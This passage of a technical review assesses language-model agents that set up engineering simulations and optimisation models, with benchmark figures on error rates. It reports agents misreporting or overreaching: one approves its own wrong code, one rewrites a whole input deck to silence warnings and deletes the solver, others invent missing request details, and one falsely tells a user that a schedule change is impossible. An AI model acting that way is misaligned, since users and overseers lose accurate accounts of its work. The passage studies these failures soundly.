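- The specification describes the right type of problem.
- The required accuracy is affordable.

If a check fails, the system redesigns the simulation up to three times or rejects the request with an explanation. In a simulation of methane ignition, for example, the Judge rejected a simple time-stepping method and required a more suitable one, because some reactions are about ten billion times faster than others and the simple method would have been unstable. After the run, the Judge tests whether the result conserves the right quantities, has the expected symmetry and stays within physical limits.

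Yang reports that without the Judge, 56 of 134 cases (42%) gave wrong answers with no warning. The checks before the run reduced this to eight (6%), and the checks afterwards to two (1.5%).

Yang used 12 of the cases to design the checks, so success on those was expected. Another 50 were deliberately difficult inputs. The remaining 72 are the best evidence, because 12 outside scientists supplied them from problems they had already solved, and an independent coordinator collected them before the test began. The system got 38 of these right without the Judge and 64 with it (89%, with a 95% confidence interval of 80 to 95%). Of the other eight, the Judge rejected five, two ran out of memory and one gave a wrong answer. Three of the rejected problems had no well-defined solution, and the other two were ambiguous requests that a person could have clarified.

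The 1.5% figure is less reliable. The text reports two undetected failures, but the list of difficult inputs includes three that the final checks missed, which would make the rate at least 2.2%. The main text and the supplement also give different versions of Claude as the underlying model. Yang, the study's only author, founded the company that develops the system and discloses this conflict of interest in the paper. Three outside researchers reproduced the results, but only for the 12 cases used to design the checks.

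Yang traces the remaining failures to problems where more than one solution satisfies the equations. Buckling is an example. If a load presses down along the steel cantilever, stood upright, the theoretical buckling load is

π²EI/(4L²) ≈ 270 kN.

At 400 kN, the beam would bend sideways and collapse. But a perfectly straight beam still satisfies the equations, with balanced forces and a compressive stress of 160 MPa, well below the yield stress of 250 MPa. A solver can return this solution, which may then pass the Judge's checks. Yang suggested changing the inputs by about 5% and flagging any large change in the result, but had not yet tested the idea.

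The Judge also depends on a correct specification, which a language model writes. If the specification gave the cantilever the wrong load, all of the Judge's checks could still pass, so the user would also need a fidelity check.

### The value of a passed self-test

The FEM-Bench results give a rough measure of how much a passed self-test should count when deciding whether to involve a person. An agent submits a function once it is satisfied with its own checks, so the share of correct submissions shows how reliable its judgement is. The table combines both harnesses and leaves out attempts that ended without a submission.

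| Model | Correct in a single response | Correct when the agent submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 145 of 164 (88%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 134 of 160 (84%) |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 107 of 144 (74%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 100 of 140 (71%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 94 of 153 (61%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 97 of 165 (59%) |

GPT-5.6 Luna's submissions were only slightly more likely to be correct than code it had never run, so its approval is almost no reason to skip a review. Claude Opus 5's approval is stronger evidence that code is correct, but about one in nine of its submissions was wrong. If an analysis relied on ten such functions and their errors were independent, all ten would be correct only 29% of the time. Newer models will probably do better, but even the two stronger models used as separate testers approved wrong code in about 9% of cases.

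As in the graphene project, a passed test is better evidence when its expected value comes from an independent source. Its conditions should also resemble the real job. A reviewer can check both without reading the whole program. A harness could alert a person whenever an agent changes an expected value after a test fails.

FEM-Bench's tasks specify almost everything, down to the order of the numbers in each array. An engineer's request usually leaves more open. If the agent fills a gap wrongly, its code can still pass all its own tests, because they can rest on the same wrong assumption. Passing them therefore doesn't remove the need to ask the engineer about unclear parts of the request.

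## Dividing work between the model and fixed code in CO2-storage simulation

When a language model sets up a simulation, ordinary code can calculate some of the inputs and check the results against the request by the same rules every time. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi tested this division of work in *Reliability by Architecture*, using a harness in which a language model reads the request and writes part of the input, while fixed code calculates the physical starting conditions and decides whether to accept the result. On two test problems, having fixed code calculate the starting conditions raised the share of acceptable simulations from zero to 100%.

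To store carbon dioxide underground, operators inject it into porous rock filled with brine, beneath a layer of much less permeable rock, the caprock, that stops the gas from rising. The team simulated this with GEOS, an open-source simulator that can calculate fluid flow, rock deformation and fault movement together. Its input deck is an XML file of nested elements with named attributes. The version the team used has roughly 275 element types and nearly 3,000 attributes.

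### Tasks for the model and for fixed code

The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mainly interprets text and fills gaps. Fixed code handles whatever someone has managed to write a rule for.

| Stage | Language model | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | Extracts the geometry, fluids, well controls and duration | Finds similar input decks and the current documentation |
| Building the input | Chooses how to build the geometry and writes components that no rule covers | Sizes the mesh, converts units, assigns materials to regions and builds components that have a rule |
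| Setting the physical state | Supplies the extracted parameters | Calculates starting pressures, well pressures and injection schedules |
| Running and repairing | Reads the error log and proposes an edit if no known correction applies | Starts GEOS, applies known corrections, tests proposed edits and counts retries |
| Judging the result | May write a summary | Applies the checks and accepts or withholds the result |

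The fixed code prepares the input deck through normalisation and synthesis. Normalisation fills in missing parts of the deck and corrects parts that don't fit together, such as a reference to an object by the wrong name. Synthesis calculates values and builds new components from the parameters in the request. Both give the same output for the same input, so an engineer can inspect the rules and reproduce a setup.

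A second, much smaller language model comments on the workflow's progress, but written rules determine the next step. Taverniers and colleagues also cite the *SimulCost* finding that models can be slower than a plain scan at tuning simulation parameters.

### Five checks

The harness applies three checks before a run and two after it.

| Check | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The deck has the structure that GEOS accepts | Every required element is present |
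| Admissibility | The values are physically possible and compatible | The rock has a positive density |
| Input fidelity | The setup matches the request | Injection has the requested rate and stopping time |
| Physics | The computed behaviour obeys physical requirements | The increase in stored CO2 equals the mass injected |
| Output fidelity | The results match the request or a reference | The right amount of CO2 is in the rock when injection stops |

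The harness accepts a simulation only if it finishes and passes every required check. It doesn't accept one with warnings or missing data, so a check it couldn't carry out doesn't count as a pass.

To find out what the physics check misses, the team switched off the pre-run checks and put seven mistakes, one at a time, into a valid deck. Four stopped GEOS at start-up. The physics check caught a fifth, a porosity of 1.8, which would mean the pores took up more space than the rock containing them. The other two runs finished and passed the physics check.

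One of these had a negative density for the solid rock, which the physics check missed because it covers only the fluid's density. The full harness rejects this value before the run. In the other, the caprock was as permeable as the storage rock, so it no longer sealed the fluid in, but the output still matched the correct deck's over the simulated period.

The caprock mistake is harder to catch because the value is normal for rock and wrong only for that layer. One of the harness's input-fidelity checks passes if any permeability in the deck is within a factor of 12 of the requested one. That check alone would miss it because the storage rock still has the right value. A check has to compare each layer with the request to catch the mistake.

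A run with poor numerical settings can also pass the physics check. In another test, the team raised the initial time step from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds and turned off a feature that helps the solver converge. The run finished and passed, and only a comparison with the original run showed that its results differed by up to 8.57%, above the 1% limit for a match.

### Eighty attempts at two flow problems

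The main experiment used two problems, each covering 365 days in a block of rock 10 km long, 10 km wide and 5 km deep. In the first, a plume of CO2 starts in the storage rock and rises. In the second, the rock starts full of brine, and CO2 enters through one well while fluid leaves through another, with each well held at a set pressure.

The team tested four versions of the harness, starting with the model alone and adding one component at a time. They ran each version ten times on each problem, with no repairs after a failed run.

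| Version | Valid decks | Accepted, plume | Accepted, two wells | Overall acceptance (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% (0–16.1%) |
| Documentation and examples added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% (0–16.1%) |
| Normalisation added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% (0–16.1%) |
| Synthesis added | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% (83.9–100%) |

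Documentation and examples show the model which elements exist and how they fit together, which is enough to write a valid deck. They don't contain the pressures for this particular problem. Both requests asked for hydrostatic pressure, the pressure that the weight of the brine above produces. If the brine had the same density ρ at every depth, the pressure at depth d would be

p = p₀ + ρgd,

where p₀ is the pressure at the top and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2,000 m, a density of 1,000 kg/m³ gives 19.7 MPa, and a density of 1,100 kg/m³ gives 21.7 MPa. In GEOS, the density comes from the chosen fluid model and changes with conditions underground. The starting pressure therefore has to come from a calculation with that fluid model, and an estimate that looks reasonable can be off by several per cent.

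The well pressures depend on this result. The request was to keep the injection well below 1.2 times the rock's initial pressure and the other well below the rock's pressure. The injection pressure must also be higher than the rock's pressure, or fluid would flow into the well. In the 19.7 MPa example, the injection pressure has to be between 19.7 and 23.7 MPa. A round figure such as 15 or 25 MPa would be valid XML but outside this range.

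The failures fit this explanation. With documentation and normalisation but no synthesis, all ten plume attempts had the wrong initial pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten two-well attempts broke the required relationship between the well pressures and the rock's pressure, and the tenth failed a pressure-limit check before the run. With synthesis added, these values were calculated from the request and the fluid model, and every attempt passed.

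Synthesis depends on normalisation, even though normalisation appears to have no effect in the table. The team reran 20 saved decks with synthesis on, and the harness accepted nine without normalisation and all 20 with it. Nine of the ten two-well decks, for example, lacked the regional pressure calculation that the new well controls needed. The team didn't test synthesis without documentation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documentation still mattered once fixed code did the calculations.

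The confidence intervals use Wilson's method. When all n attempts succeed, the lower end of the 95% interval is

n / (n + 1.96²) = 20 / 23.84 = 83.9%.

Even after 20 successes in a row, the true acceptance rate could therefore be as low as about 84%. That is still far above the interval for no successes, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, both intervals describe further attempts at the same two problems, which the team used while writing the rules. The team had no separate test problems. It also wrote both the rules and the checks, so both could contain the same mistakes.

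The team also tried fixed code on OpenFOAM inputs, without the GEOS harness. One case, heat flow through five connected regions, needs 56 consistent files. Given a complete working example with the same layout, the model wrote only about 43 files, and none of its five attempts ran. With fixed code supplying the missing files, all five ran and passed their checks. The gain was smaller for a collapsing column of water, where the model was given written guidance but no example files. Fixed code raised the pass rate there from 10% to 50% for smooth flow and from 10% to 60% for turbulent flow.

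### An injection schedule that passed the mass-balance check

While developing the harness, the team requested an injection of 2 kg of CO2 per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The total to inject was

2 kg/s × 1,460 days × 86,400 s/day = 252,288,000 kg.

The generated decks injected 5 or 10 kg/s instead and didn't stop when they should have. If injection had continued until day 3,650, the total would have been 6.25 times the correct amount at 5 kg/s and 12.5 times at 10 kg/s.

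These runs still passed the mass-balance check because it compares the CO2 injected with the increase in stored CO2, and both amounts come from the simulation itself.

Omitting a setting could cause this kind of mistake. GEOS's *Datastructure Index*, the reference for its input files, lists 10⁹⁹ as the default end time for a fluid source, far beyond the end of any simulation, so a source with no specified end time is valid and injects for the whole run. Taverniers and colleagues don't say whether the faulty decks omitted the end time or set it wrongly.

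The harness now builds the injection schedule with fixed code and checks its rate, units and duration against the request. After the run, the stored CO2 must be within 1% of 252,288,000 kg when injection stops and must then change by less than 1% of that amount. Five new runs met both requirements, and the largest error was less than one part in a million. These runs show that the harness handles this mistake now that its developers know about it.

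### Local repair

Another failure during development occurred when the model tried to fix GEOS warnings about events, the entries in the deck that control when each part of the calculation runs. The model rewrote the whole deck, and the warnings disappeared. But the rewrite also removed the event that ran the solver, so GEOS exited without taking any time steps.

The harness now keeps the existing deck and tries to change as little of it as possible. If the harness has no set correction for an error, it gives the model the request, the deck and the error messages, and the model proposes an edit. For a deck that the user supplies, the edit must name the exact attribute or element to change. The model can delete an element only if nothing else in the deck refers to it. Fixed code applies the edit to a copy of the deck, checks the result and discards it if the check fails. The harness also limits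 the number of retries, as CAX-Agent does.

In MarkovSim, Lei and colleagues restrict repairs differently, letting each one change only the current modelling step. This protects finished work but could make a mistake from an earlier step harder to fix.

Taverniers and colleagues tested local repair by putting three defects into valid decks.

| Defect | Without repair | Accepted edit |
|---|---|---|
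| A well's control settings have a broken reference | The run stops | Correct one attribute |
| A table of relative permeability, which describes how easily CO2 and brine flow when they share the pores, is missing | The run stops | Insert the table, using values from the request |
| The reference to the rock-deformation solver is broken | The run stops | Correct one attribute |

In each case, the first edit repaired the simulation, which then passed every required check. For the third defect, the team compared pressure, stress and displacement with the original run in five regions at 33 times, and all 495 values matched.

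This test is narrow because the team chose three defects that the harness could already repair, and all three produced visible errors. The team also reports that valid decks stayed unchanged with repair switched on, but repair starts only after a failure, so it never ran on those decks.

Decks that the model generates itself have weaker protection. During a repair, the model can return a revised version of the whole file. The harness rejects the revision if it removes certain things, such as a type of solver or all the wells, but allows changes to values, so later checks have to catch a repair that changes the requested problem.

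### When the harness stops for a person

The harness can pause and bring in an expert for several reasons. It saves the request, the inputs, the state of each step and the edits it has already tried, so the expert can see what happened and the workflow can resume afterwards. These are the three main triggers:

| Trigger | Response | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The harness recognises an ambiguity but has no rule for resolving it | It stops for clarification | None reported |
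| An input or runtime error remains after the retries run out | It sends the problem to a person | None reported, since each seeded defect needed only one edit |
| The request combines features that are known to be incompatible | It sends the request to a person before writing a deck | One request, which it handled correctly |

The third trigger concerns faults and wells. In the version of GEOS that the team used, a simulation can't both create a fault during the run and contain an internal well. If a deck includes both, it passes the schema check, but the simulation stops before the first time step. An engineer can avoid the conflict by building the fault into the mesh beforehand or by replacing the well with a simpler source of fluid. The test request ruled out both options, and the harness passed the request to a person without generating a deck or using any retries.

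This kind of handoff is useful because the person receives a specific decision, namely which requirement to relax. But it works only for conflicts that someone has already found and written into the harness.

The team also tested whether a language model could find problems that the rules don't cover. They wrote 12 valid inputs and made a faulty copy of each that contradicted one stated requirement. None of the fixed checks could tell the two versions apart. A model acting as a critic found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the valid inputs and sent the other 11 to a person.

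If ten in every 100 inputs were faulty, then at these rates the critic would flag all ten, along with about 83 of the 90 valid ones. An engineer would have to review 93 inputs, and only about one in nine would contain a mistake. The sample is small, but the critic fell far short of the 11 approvals the team had required in advance, so they left it out of the main system. The critic also proposed a correction for each faulty input in the sample. Seven corrections passed the existing checks, but one of those changed an unrelated output setting.

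### A stricter boundary in FEniCS

The GEOS harness still lets the model write parts of the input that no rule covers. Upadhyay and Reinhart (2026) gave the model a smaller role in *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS*. FEniCS is an open-source library in which users write out the equations they want to solve, so a model that writes FEniCS code can get the equations wrong.

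In this system, the model fills in a form with fixed fields for the material, geometry, supports, loads and type of physics. Ordinary code checks the form and passes it to one of five templates that people wrote and tested. The templates cover elastic materials, rubber-like materials, metals that deform permanently, stresses from heating, and fracture. The model writes code only to describe the geometry of shapes that aren't in a built-in catalogue.

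The templates agreed with known solutions to within 1% on the simpler problems and within about 5% on the harder ones. The model built nine of ten unusual shapes. It failed three times on a plate with a rounded slot, and each time the geometry check rejected the result.

The form is the weaker point. In a test with 15 requests, the model filled it in validly for nine on the first try and for all 15 after retries. But two of the requests were deliberately vague and three were invalid. One was just the word "Beam." Another described a steel cube with no supports or loads. A valid form needs details that these requests didn't contain, so the model must have made them up, when it would have been better to ask for them.

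The system doesn't always fill such gaps. It rejected a short request for an L-shaped bracket that left out the material and most of the supports and loads. Upadhyay and Reinhart say that the system shouldn't silently invent such details, and that their 15-request test measures repair, not refusal. Even so, a user can't count on the system to ask a question or return an error when a request is incomplete.

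The full request for the bracket also contradicted itself by specifying a "downward shear traction" of 50 MPa on the top face of the upright arm. Shear acts along a surface, but a downward force on a horizontal face pushes straight into it. By a simple estimate, a downward pressure of 50 MPa would shorten the 80 mm steel arm by about 0.02 mm and leave it far below its yield stress of 250 MPa. In the simulation, the bracket yielded at a load of about 21 MPa and moved by up to 51 mm, so the simulated load or supports probably differed from a literal reading of the request. Upadhyay and Reinhart present the bracket as a demonstration of the workflow, not an engineering assessment, but it shows that a tested template can't determine what the user meant.

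### Where the rules end

Both systems work well only where people have already written the rules. The FEniCS system needs a new template to handle a sixth type of physics, and none of its existing templates can handle contact between parts. The GEOS harness is more flexible because the model can write components that no rule covers. But the 80-attempt experiment gives little reason to rely on that flexibility, since every attempt failed when the model had to set the initial state and well pressures itself.

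The harness can also handle harder problems once someone has written a procedure for them. The team wrote one for rock with three faults that could slip, covering the fluid properties, the initial stresses and the behaviour of the faults. The harness then went from a written request to an accepted simulation in 10.9 minutes, and the stored CO2 was within 0.4 kg of the requested 60 million kg. This was a single run, and the faults never slipped or opened, so it didn't test the most difficult behaviour.

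Rules also don't help with an ambiguity that nobody notices. When synthesis fills a gap with a default, it records the value and the reason but doesn't ask the user to approve the value. It can't keep such a record for values the model writes, because nothing in the deck shows whether they came from the request or the model's guess.

*Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) reports an unstated assumption in a simulation set up by JutulGPT, an agent that simulates oil and water in underground rock. The user told the agent to ask about important decisions and state all its assumptions. It asked about porosity, viscosity, wells and several other details, but not whether the fluids could be compressed, because its code used a function that made them compressible by default. The agent hadn't treated this as a choice, so it left it out of its list of assumptions.

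A second agent exposed the omission when it rebuilt the simulation from the first agent's technical report. The report didn't specify how density changes with pressure, so the second agent made the fluids incompressible. Both simulations finished and conserved mass, but the fluids moved differently. Water and oil formed a patchy mixture in the original, while in the rebuilt version the water quickly sank below the oil and ran along the bottom layer.

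Lie and colleagues suggest giving the agent a checklist of the simulator's defaults, so that it either records each one or asks the user to confirm it. The GEOS reference lists the default for every optional attribute, so ordinary code could compile much of this checklist. But with nearly 3,000 attributes, asking about every default would overload the user, much as the critic did, so someone would still have to decide which ones the agent should ask about.

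Human experts also leave choices unrecorded. *Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations* (Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues, 2025) compared results from 18 groups that had simulated the same problems from an unusually detailed description. Unreported choices affected the results at least as much as the reported computational choices. When Taverniers and colleagues reran an expert's GEOS deck for one of these problems, the amount of mobile CO2 in one region closely matched the published GEOS result, but after 1,000 simulated years part of the seal held 3.2 times as much CO2 as in the published result. An expert who takes over an ambiguous request can therefore add hidden assumptions of their own, unless the harness also prompts them to record their choices.

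## Changing a school district's optimisation model by conversation

Setting up an optimiser means specifying what people want from a design or plan, which they often can't state exactly in advance. An agent that uses one turns a request into decision variables, an objective and constraints, calls the solver and explains the result. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested agents that plan school start times in San Francisco and revise the model as the user reacts to each schedule. The most successful agent could change the model only through four predefined tools, which prevented some serious mistakes but also limited what a user could ask for.

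### An optimal plan with two buses too many

Suppose a school district has to carry 300 students and asks an agent for the cheapest mix of buses. A large bus seats 60 and costs $400 a day, a small bus seats 30 and costs $250, and the district has only three large buses. With L large buses and S small ones, the model is

minimise 400L + 250S

subject to 60L + 30S ≥ 300 and L ≤ 3,

where L and S are whole numbers and can't be negative. The best plan uses three large buses and four small ones and costs $2,200.

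If the agent leaves out L ≤ 3, the solver returns a plan with five large buses, at a total cost of $2,000, and the status "optimal". That status is accurate for the model the solver received. A seat costs $6.67 on a large bus and $8.33 on a small one, so no plan can provide 300 seats for less than $2,000. But the district doesn't have five large buses. Reversing the constraint to L ≥ 3 gives the same result.

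Other statuses give the agent a clearer signal. If the district also had only three small buses, it would have at most 270 seats, and the solver would report "infeasible". "Unbounded" means that the objective can improve without limit, as when the agent maximises the number of seats but forgets to limit the buses. This almost always comes from a mistake in the model. An infeasible result may come from a mistake or from conflicts between the user's requirements, so the agent shouldn't just delete constraints until the solver finds an answer.

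A harness can look for wrong formulations by changing a number in the request and checking which way the result moves. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) presents a set of such tests. For example, having more large buses should never make the best plan more expensive. If the district had six large buses, the reversed constraint would become L ≥ 6 and the cost would rise from $2,000 to $2,400, which exposes the mistake. The model with the missing constraint would pass this test because its cost wouldn't change.

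Li and Hai's tests raised no false alarms on correct models and caught 56.1% of the main formulation errors. They also tried flagging any model whose result barely changes when a limit is changed. This could catch the missing bus limit, but it also flagged 54.9% of the correct models, since many limits don't affect the best plan.

### How often generated models run but are wrong

In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to write programs for 561 optimisation problems. Of the 4,602 programs that ended with the status "optimal", 338 (7.3%) had the wrong objective value. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15.2% for Qwen 3 32B.

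These figures may miss some errors. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ORSMT* that different constraints can lead to the same best value. For example, if the district had five large buses, the model without a bus limit would still give the right answer, and the mistake would matter only once a bus went in for repair.

The problems in that test were fully specified. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 31 tasks from paid consulting projects, with the clients' original materials. Depending on the language model, 45% to 88% of the agents' solutions met every client constraint. Those that did were, on average, about as good as the experts', so most of the gap between agents and experts came from solutions that the client couldn't use.

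Asking a model to review its own work helps less with wrong answers than with crashes. In a test reported in *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three rounds of self-review corrected 66.7% of the errors that made a program fail or return "infeasible", but only 21.4% of those that produced a wrong answer without a failure.

### Ten schools and three start times

The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) wanted to standardise its start times. An earlier attempt in Boston had failed because the people affected felt excluded, so researchers in San Francisco gave principals, parents and administrators interactive spreadsheets to explore possible schedules. Drossman and colleagues studied whether an agent could play a similar role.

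They used a simplified problem with ten schools and 5,857 students. Each school must start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. The model has two objectives, both to be minimised:

- The peak load is the largest number of students who start at the same time. It stands in for transport costs, because a higher peak requires more buses.
- The average change is the mean number of minutes by which schools move from their current start times.

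The conversation begins with a proposed schedule that has a peak of 2,565 students and an average change of 8.5 minutes.

### Code or tools

The simplest of the four agents works like an ordinary chatbot. It starts with no information about the district, writes Python code to solve the problem, and reads the solver's raw output.

The other three agents receive a prompt that describes the schools, the basic model and how to talk to users. Two of them change the model by writing Julia code. One reads raw values such as x₃,₂ = 1, and the other gets a readable schedule, which Drossman and colleagues call a processed solution. Processing matters because an agent that misreads the raw values can present a schedule that the solver never produced.

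The fourth agent also gets processed solutions, but it writes no code. It has tools to:

- require or forbid a start time for a particular school
- change the weight of either objective
- set an upper limit on either objective
- remove a constraint.

### Simulated parents and principals

Language models played the users, including parents, principals and transport coordinators. Each user had hidden preferences about one school's start time, the peak load and the average change. Drossman and colleagues combined 109 sets of preferences with two ways of speaking (vague or precise) and two kinds of feedback on each schedule to make 436 simulated users. The feedback showed either whether the schedule was the best possible for that user or which preferences it met.

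A schedule's score is its value to the user divided by the highest value that any schedule could give. For example, one simulated parent at Ortega, a prekindergarten, wanted an early start. In the parent's hidden preferences, a 7:50 start was worth 0.252 and an 8:40 start 0.126. An average change of up to 11.5 minutes was worth 0.416, and a peak below 2,500 students was worth 0.332. No schedule could satisfy all three preferences, and the highest possible total was 0.748. These are four of the schedules the parent saw:

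| Ortega's start | Average change | Peak load | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 (initial proposal) | 8.5 minutes | 2,565 | 0.56 |
| 7:50 | 19.5 minutes | 2,453 | 0.78 |
| 8:40 | 11.5 minutes | 2,565 | 0.72 |
| 9:30 (final schedule) | 11.5 minutes | 2,453 | 1.00 |

The parent first asked for an earlier start but accepted the latest one after seeing how the alternatives would affect the other schools. An agent that stopped after carrying out the first request would have scored 0.78.

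### Results for the four agents

A conversation succeeded if it reached a schedule with a score of 1. All the agents in this table used GPT-4.1:

| Agent | Average score | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, no prompt, raw output | 0.81 | 31.4% | 8.8 |
| Code, prompt, raw output | 0.84 | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| Code, prompt, processed solutions | 0.88 | 54.8% | 6.1 |
| Tools, prompt, processed solutions | 0.93 | 65.1% | 6.5 |

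The agent with tools succeeded much more often when it could hold a conversation with the user. When it could reply only once, it succeeded 16.7% of the time, or 26.3% if the simulated user tried to explain everything at the start.

The effect of the prompt is hard to isolate, because the agents that received it also switched from Python to Julia and no longer had to run the solver themselves. The language models are also old. With GPT-5, the chatbot-like agent's success rate rose to 44.7%, while the agent with tools stayed about the same at 63.3%. Drossman and colleagues didn't repeat the other two designs with GPT-5, so it is unclear whether tools still outperform code when a newer model has a good prompt.

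Real users may also behave differently. The simulated users could check whether a schedule was the best possible for them, which a real parent can't do.

### A school with no start time

In one conversation, a code-writing agent suggested to the simulated principal of Everett Middle School that they let some schools go without a start time to show how tight the schedule was. The principal agreed, and the agent changed the constraint for McCoppin, another prekindergarten, from exactly one start time to at most one. The solver could then lower the peak by leaving out McCoppin's 225 students, just as the bus model could save money by using buses that don't exist.

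The same code counted from one, as Julia does, to get McCoppin's index, but from zero to get Everett's. If the schools were in their published order, a constraint meant for Everett would have applied to Galileo, the largest high school. A principal is unlikely to notice either mistake. Drossman and colleagues describe such errors as a consistent pattern but don't report how often they occurred.

The agent with tools can't make these changes, because none of its tools can leave a school without a start time and the tools identify schools by name. People who understand the problem decide in advance which changes are valid, as with the fixed code in the GEOS harness.

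### Requests that the tools can't express

The simulated users cared only about a school's start time, the peak load and the average change, all of which the tools cover. The experiment therefore tested the advantages of predefined tools but not their main weakness.

Real users would probably ask for other things. The average change, for instance, counts every school equally. Moving the Transition Training Center, which has five students, from 7:50 to 8:40 adds three minutes to the average, as does the same move at Galileo, which has 1,851 students. A parent might reasonably ask the agent to count students instead of schools, but none of the agent's tools can change how the model measures disruption.

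The agent should then tell the user that it can't represent the request and refer the request to someone who can change the model. It could also offer the nearest available option, such as forbidding a start time at Galileo, as long as it explains how that differs from the request. The published prompt includes an instruction to ask when a request is unclear, but none for clear requests that the tools can't express.

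The agent did handle one simpler case well. The Ortega parent initially suggested a time close to the current 9:20 start. The agent explained that only three times were available and asked whether 7:50 or 8:40 would be better.

Letting the agent write code for unusual requests would remove the limit but bring back the risk of a broken model. A safer compromise would have an optimisation expert review each new constraint before anyone uses the result, and turn common requests into new tools.

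### Infeasible requests and misread results

The simulated Everett principal also asked the agent with tools to keep Everett at 9:30 but reduce the average change. The agent reported that the average couldn't go below 16 minutes. It offered to relax that limit, try an earlier start for Everett or focus on reducing disruption at particular schools.

This is a good response because it identifies the conflict and lets the user decide what to give up, but the agent could have been more precise. The lowest possible average change for any schedule is 8.5 minutes, with Everett moving by ten minutes. Moving Everett by 90 minutes instead adds eight minutes to the average, so the minimum with that move is 16.5 minutes. The agent could have found this figure by minimising the average change alone.

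An agent with valid tools can still explain a result incorrectly. When Ortega was at 8:40, the parent asked whether letting the other schools move more would lower the peak. The agent tried limits of 16 and 20 minutes on the average change. Both times it got a schedule with an average change of 14.5 minutes and a peak of 2,560, and it concluded that more flexibility wouldn't lower the peak.

That conclusion was wrong. Moving Everett to 9:30 would have cut the peak to 2,227, with an average change of 19.5 minutes. The solver didn't choose this schedule because it was minimising a weighted sum of both objectives, with the peak measured in hundreds of students. If the weights were equal, which fits the schedules in this conversation, the totals are

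14.5 + 25.60 = 40.10 for the schedule it returned

19.5 + 22.27 = 41.77 for the schedule with the lower peak.

The 20-minute limit allowed more change but did not reward it. To answer the parent's question, the agent needed to weight the peak much more heavily, which its tools allowed. An agent should therefore make the quantity a user asks about the objective before telling them that a result is impossible. Drossman and colleagues present this conversation as typical of high-quality ones, and its score of 1 doesn't reflect the false statement.

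### Choices that belong to the district

The optimiser can find the best schedule for given weights, but it can't determine what the weights should be. With equal weights, 100 fewer students at the peak are worth one minute of average change. That exchange rate comes from the modeller's decision to divide the number of students by 100. These three schedules show what is at stake:

| Schedule | Average change | Peak load |
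|---|---|---|
| Initial proposal | 8.5 minutes | 2,565 |
| Galileo moves to 8:40 and Balboa to 7:50 | 11.5 minutes | 2,453 |
| Everett moves to 9:30 | 16.5 minutes | 2,173 |

None of the options is better than another on both objectives, so the choice depends on how much disruption a smaller bus fleet is worth. An agent should show users these options instead of choosing the weights for them.

Adjusting only the weights can also exclude a reasonable option. If the average change has weight 1 and the peak has weight w, the schedule that swaps Galileo and Balboa beats the initial proposal only when w is above about 2.7. Moving Everett beats the initial proposal once w exceeds about 2.0, and it beats the swap whenever w is above about 2.7, so no choice of weights makes the solver pick the swap. The solver does pick it if the agent limits the peak to 2,500 and then minimises the average change.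 An agent that could adjust only the weights would never have offered the swap, which is the schedule the Ortega parent finally accepted.

The experiment scored each schedule by one simulated user's preferences, so a perfect score doesn't mean that families at the other nine schools would accept that schedule. An agent can let a parent explore schedules freely, but the district has to decide which one to adopt.

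## Asking a dispatcher for the facts that change a plan

The San Francisco agents had the district's data and mainly had to find out what a user wanted. A planning agent may also lack facts about the problem itself. A dispatcher might ask for the shortest routes without mentioning that one driver has to be back early, and an optimiser would then return an "optimal" plan that nobody can carry out. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Ask2Decide benchmark to test whether agents ask for such facts. The four language models tested usually produced workable plans when they had every fact, but failed on most tasks when they had to ask for missing ones. The work is ongoing, so the figures from this November 2026 version may change.

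### Facts that only the operator knows

Ask2Decide has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and scheduling work in a factory. The agent receives a short request and a set of records. It can ask an operator questions, run a solver and submit plans. A person or a language model plays the operator, who has a few notes about facts that are missing from the records or recorded incorrectly. For example, a truck may have broken down that morning, or a carer's certificate may have lapsed. Of the 235 hidden facts, 48% change a number in the optimisation model, 25% add a constraint, 18% take something out of use and 9% change the objective.

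The operator answers only questions about specific objects, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" It doesn't answer general questions such as "Any other constraints?", because answering one could reveal every note. The operator can send at most 15 messages. The agent is told that its first plan counts, so it should ask before it plans. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

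### Plan loss and regret

A grading program scores each plan under the true conditions. If the goal is to minimise cost, f(x) is the cost of plan x and z is the cost of the best possible plan, then the loss is

ℓ(x) = 1 if nobody can carry out the plan

ℓ(x) = min{1, (f(x) − z) / |z|} otherwise.

A perfect plan has a loss of 0, and a workable plan that costs 10% too much has a loss of 0.1.

To value a hidden fact, a solver compares the problem without the fact and the problem with it. An agent that hasn't asked doesn't know which version is true, but it still has to commit to one plan. The regret is the loss of the safest plan, the one with the best worst case:

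Δ = min over x of max{ℓ₀(x), ℓ₁(x)},

where ℓ₀ is the loss without the fact and ℓ₁ is the loss with it. Decision theorists call this minimax regret.

In the earlier school-bus example, suppose the records list five large buses, but two are in for repair. The best plan is then the $2,200 mix of three large and four small buses, not the $2,000 plan with five large ones. The five-bus plan has a loss of 0 if the records are right and 1 if they are wrong. The mixed plan has a loss of 0.10 if the records are right, because it costs $200 more than necessary, and 0 if they are wrong. The mixed plan has the smaller worst-case loss, so the regret is 0.10.

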